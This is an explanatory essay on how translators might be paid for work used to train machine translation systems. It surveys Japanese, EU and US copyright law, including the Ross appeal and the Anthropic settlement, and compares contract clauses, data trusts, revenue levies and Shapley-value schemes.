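In 2024, a committee advising the Japanese government concluded that Article 30-4 does not apply when developers further train a model on a small set of one creator's works to reproduce the creative expression those works share, because this counts as enjoyment. A company that trained a model to imitate one translator's novels might therefore need permission. The committee's examples of unreasonable harm concern the market for databases compiled for information analysis. Those examples might help an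 agency that sells translation memories as training data, but they would not obviously help the translators who wrote them.

A translator with a good case would still have to own the copyright, prove that the developer used the text, and show that the model copies creative expression rather than just style. Proving use is especially difficult because Japanese copyright law does not require developers to disclose what they trained on. The law also gives rightsholders no way to opt out.

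### The European Union's opt-out

EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material with software) unless the rightsholder has opted out. For material on the public web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content.

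These rules give the printer maker more control than its translator. The company can opt out for its whole website, while a freelancer who has transferred the rights has none left to reserve. A literary translator who kept the rights might learn from a developer's summary that the developer used a certain collection of books, but would still have to find out whether it included their translation. Opting out brings in money only if the developer wants the text enough to negotiate.

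The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian website publisher brought over Google's Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised them not to answer the two questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

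*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training anyway. It accepts that training involves reproducing works, but finds that this does not conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rightsholders. That reasoning favours developers, since it would leave the opt-out as rightsholders' main protection.

Szpunar was more favourable to the publisher on retrieval. He thinks a chatbot may infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances when it retrieves their articles to answer a user's question. Some translation systems similarly look up stored human translations while they work. But translators don't have press publishers' special right, so they would need to rely on ordinary copyright, if they still owned it.

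### Bartz, Kadrey and Ross in the United States

The United States has no copyright rule specific to AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges decide each case separately, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup reached this conclusion for books that Anthropic had acquired legally, but he did not accept that keeping the millions of pirated books it had downloaded was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge expressly limited the decision to the evidence in that case. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of a translated novel and train on it without paying the translator anything more.

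*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had the opposite outcome, and its facts are closer to translation. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database. Its editors write headnotes (short summaries of points of law) and link each one to a passage in a court's judgment. To build a rival AI search engine, the start-up Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, and the best answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Like a translation memory, Westlaw contained matched inputs and outputs that people had created for another purpose.

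A federal appeals court ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In an opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while hoping to become a direct competitor.

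Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Before the hearing, Jahner noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) that Ross's AI did not generate text, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the developers in the larger lawsuits compete with the people suing them. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, nevertheless writes in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that generative AI developers have reason to worry.

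The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger could matter a great deal for technical translation. There are few natural ways to tell a German reader to switch off the scanner, so a court might find that many segments in the manual have no protection. But if a one-sentence summary of a legal rule is creative enough for copyright, some technical translations may be too.

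The *Ross* ruling would be most useful to an agency whose rival had copied its translation memories to train a competing system. According to Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the lower court also gave weight to the harm to Thomson Reuters' market for AI training data, and translation agencies already sell such data. The freelancers who wrote the translations would gain nothing directly. Similarly, the plaintiff in *Ross* was Thomson Reuters, not the editors who wrote the headnotes. The ruling also doesn't stop an agency from training on memories it owns, and Thomson Reuters itself used its headnotes to train an AI search tool.

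### Did translators share in the Anthropic settlement?

Some literary translators can share in the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle the *Bartz* case, but most translators cannot. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have since appealed.

The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for claimants, reports 482,460 eligible works, of which authors and publishers claimed 440,490. The administrator scheduled the first payments, of $2,203.56 for each undisputed work, for the week of 23 November 2026. That was about 70% of the total per work, which should be roughly $3,150. By default, authors and publishers split the money equally, except for educational books.

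According to another Authors Guild guide, also called *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), translators are eligible if their translation is on the list of works and their contract entitles them to royalties. Translators who were owed only a lump sum get nothing. If the publisher takes half of the $3,150 and the translator and original author split the rest equally, the translator would get about $790. Actual shares depend on the contracts, and a court-appointed official resolves disputes.

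The settlement covers only books that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The parties also removed foreign editions from the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that foreign and unregistered works made up the vast majority of the roughly seven million pirated works. Someone who translates American novels for German publishers will therefore probably receive nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded the translations. Those who translate into English for American publishers had a better chance. The settlement does nothing for people who translate manuals, contracts or websites.

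The payments also compensate for piracy rather than training. Alsup allowed the authors and publishers to sue as a group only over the pirated copies, so the settlement does not establish that developers owe anyone for training on books they acquired legally.

### Why does one translator have so little bargaining power?

Suppose 100,000 translators have each supplied an equal share of a translation system's training data, and the system makes fewer errors as the data grow:

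error rate = k × n^(−0.1)

Here *n* is the number of translators whose work the developer can use, and *k* is a constant. The numbers are invented, but diminishing returns of this kind are common in machine learning. The table shows what would happen if some translators withdrew their work and the developer had to retrain the system without it.

| Translators who withdraw | Increase in the error rate |
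|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 7% |
| 90,000 | 26% |
| 99,000 | 58% |

A developer has no reason to pay one translator more than a trivial sum, because retraining without that person's work would make no noticeable difference. But it might pay a great deal to stop 90,000 from leaving together. Their joint effect of 26% is almost three times the sum of their individual effects, because the translators who leave can no longer make up for each other's absence.

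Even a large group of translators has limited bargaining power. They can refuse to supply new work, but they usually cannot make a developer delete work it already has. The developer may also switch to monolingual text or synthetic translation pairs, which seem to work well for the languages most translators use. If half of the translators hold out for a better price, the other half can sell immediately, so everyone is tempted to leave the group.

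Translators of small languages are easier to organise and harder to replace. A few dozen translators of Ladin could plausibly all agree not to let their work be used for training. But a developer probably earns very little from Ladin, so it might leave the language out.

### Consent and pay clauses

The most direct of Yamada's four proposals is to cover AI training in translators' contracts. A clause could state whether the client or agency may train AI on the translation, for what purpose and at what price. Yamada wants professional bodies, including the International Federation of Translators (FIT), national associations and Britain's Society of Authors, to develop and promote model contracts. In a 2025 position paper, FIT called for transparency about how developers use data, and for respect for intellectual property.

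At the median Belgian agency rate of €0.09 a word, a 10% supplement for training would add €18 to the €180 fee for a 2,000-word manual. But the agency could lower its basic rate to €0.082, which would bring the total back to about €180. The supplement raises pay only if the translator can refuse the lower rate, and a freelancer whom the agency can easily replace usually can't.

A collective agreement could prevent this, and there are a few precedents. Moorkens and Lewis mention one between Italian literary translators and publishers, and another for Medicaid translators in the state of Washington. But many translators don't think collective action is appropriate, and some believe that competition law forbids freelancers from agreeing on prices. The legal risk depends on the country and the terms of the agreement. A model clause that requires consent for training but leaves the price open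 should be safer than a fixed rate.

Contracts also do not bind developers who collect translations from the public web. To address this, Yamada proposes machine-readable labels that show whether a developer may train on a text, and a change to Japanese law to add an opt-out and require disclosure. The labels would need support from clients and agencies, who control the files.

### Collective licences and data trusts

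In music, organisations such as ASCAP in the United States and JASRAC in Japan license the work of many members at once and distribute the fees. Yamada proposes similar bodies, in the form of data trusts, to manage translation memories and post-editing data on the contributors' behalf. A developer could then buy one licence instead of negotiating with thousands of freelancers.

Moorkens and Lewis proposed a shared collection of translation data that translators would own. Members could have different levels of rights, from viewing and contributing data to removing their own work or selling access. The collection could not compete with large companies on research, but it might become valuable enough that those companies would pay for access. Shared collections such as MyMemory and the TAUS Data Cloud already exist, but translation buyers and agencies, not translators, control them.

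A songwriter who joins ASCAP usually has rights to license, whereas a commercial translator may have none left. A data trust would therefore need agencies and clients to join, or new contracts that let translators keep some rights. The printer maker might well refuse to share the manual for a printer it hasn't announced. The trust would also have to pay for storage and quality checks before it had any income.

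Developers can already get a great deal of parallel text for free, so a trust would have to offer something better. It could supply recent translations in specialist fields, with reliable information about how people produced them. Moorkens and Lewis think a trusted third party could record translators' wishes about the use of their work while complying with data protection law. The third party could also pay translators while keeping their names private.

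### How much could a levy raise?

A levy would avoid most of the problems with ownership. The government would take a percentage of machine translation companies' revenue and pay it into a fund for translators. Nobody would have to prove that a particular system had learned from a particular translation. Many countries already charge a levy on recording devices or blank media to compensate artists for private copying.

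Direct sales of machine translation came to an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, according to a BBC figure that Colliander (2026) cites in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. In 2019, Moorkens and Lewis gave FIT's membership, through national associations, as 80,000. A 10% levy divided equally among that many people would give each of them

(0.10 × $1.4 billion) ÷ 80,000 = $1,750 a year

The next table compares this with payments to the 6.867 million people in China's official industry count, which uses a much broader definition.

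| Share of revenue | Total | Each of 80,000 people | Each of 6.867 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $70 million | $875 | $10 |
| 10% | $140 million | $1,750 | $20 |
| 25% | $350 million | $4,375 | $51 |
| 100% | $1.4 billion | $17,500 | $204 |

A levy of this kind could not replace a lost income. The $1,750 payment is about 3% of the median pay of employed translators and interpreters in the United States. Even if the whole revenue went to the smaller group, each person would get less than a third of that median.

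The right number of recipients is uncertain. FIT's figure leaves out translators who don't belong to an association, and neither count includes everyone whose old work is in the training data, such as translators who have since retired.

The revenue figure is probably too low for this purpose. It excludes ordinary AI subscriptions, although many people now translate with general chatbots. Free services also have no direct sales to tax. At a 10% rate, each additional $1 billion of revenue would add $1,250 to each of the 80,000 payments, but somebody would have to decide how much of a chatbot subscription counts as translation.

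A charge by volume would also apply to free services. Colliander reports that Google Translate processes about a trillion words a month. At $1 per million words, Google would pay $12 million a year, or $150 for each of the 80,000.

The fund might achieve more by spending the money collectively than by making small individual payments. $140 million would pay for 14,000 training placements a year at $10,000 each. This would also avoid the cost of sending millions of people $20. But the placements would mainly help people entering the trade, and do little for an experienced freelancer who had lost most of their clients.

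### Can developers pay people by their contribution?

In the interview published by WYSO, Lanier was looking for ways to pay translators and others for the value they add to technology. Paying each person according to how much worse the system would be without their work would distribute only a small part of the value they create together. In the earlier example, removing any one person's work makes the system 0.0001% worse, and 100,000 such effects add up to only 10%, but if all the translators withdrew, the system would have no training data.

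The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this shortfall. It averages how much value each translator adds when translators join one at a time, across every possible order. The averages always add up to the full value. If everyone supplies equally useful data, the result is the same as an equal split. If the data differ, a translator of a scarce language may earn more. But ten people can join in about 3.6 million different orders, so a calculation for 100,000 people would have to be a rough approximation.

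Nobody can trace a neural system's output back to one translator, so developers cannot pay translators each time a system uses what it learned from them. They could instead pay for the number of words each translator supplied, if someone kept a record. Agencies usually delete translators' names from translation memories, so this would be much easier for future work than for past work. For past work, a levy shared equally among translators is more realistic.

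### Have translators already been paid?

Developers and agencies can object that translators already received a fee and agreed to hand over their work. A carpenter who builds tables for a restaurant gets nothing more when the restaurant makes money from them. This objection is strongest for recent contracts that explicitly allow training, and for staff whose employer pays them to produce text it can reuse.

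It is weaker for older work. A freelancer who delivered a manual in 1998 could not have asked for more money to cover neural machine translation, because neither side knew it would exist. Contracts often transfer rights to uses nobody has thought of yet, so the agency may be legally entitled to train on the manual, but this does not settle whether the price was fair. Societies chose, through laws and contracts, to give songwriters but not carpenters royalties for later uses of their work, and they could choose differently for translators.

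The case for paying translators for past work rests on fairness, because paying for a translation from 1998 does not produce new ones. A government mainly worried about running out of training data would do better to commission new translations in languages that have few.

### Would payment make translation less accessible?

Cheap translation benefits far more people than professional translators could serve. Google (2012) estimated that its system translated as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year. Colliander reports that Google Translate now has more than a billion users a month. Yamada acknowledges that machine translation has helped in health care, disaster response and support for refugees, but argues that these benefits do not justify leaving unpaid the translators whose work made them possible.

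The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the sums are small. Spread across a billion users, a fund of $140 million a year comes to 14 cents each. Companies could pass that charge on without making machine translation unaffordable. Requiring permission from every rightsholder would be far more disruptive, since developers might drop small languages rather than search for the owners of old texts.

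The burden could still fall on the wrong developers. Google can afford licences and lawyers much more easily than a university building a free system for a small language. Yamada distinguishes open models, such as No Language Left Behind and OPUS-MT, which anyone can download, from commercial models whose owners charge for access. A levy could exempt the open ones, although a company can release a model for free and still profit by selling related services. A levy on dedicated translation software alone would also favour general chatbots, which now compete for the same work.
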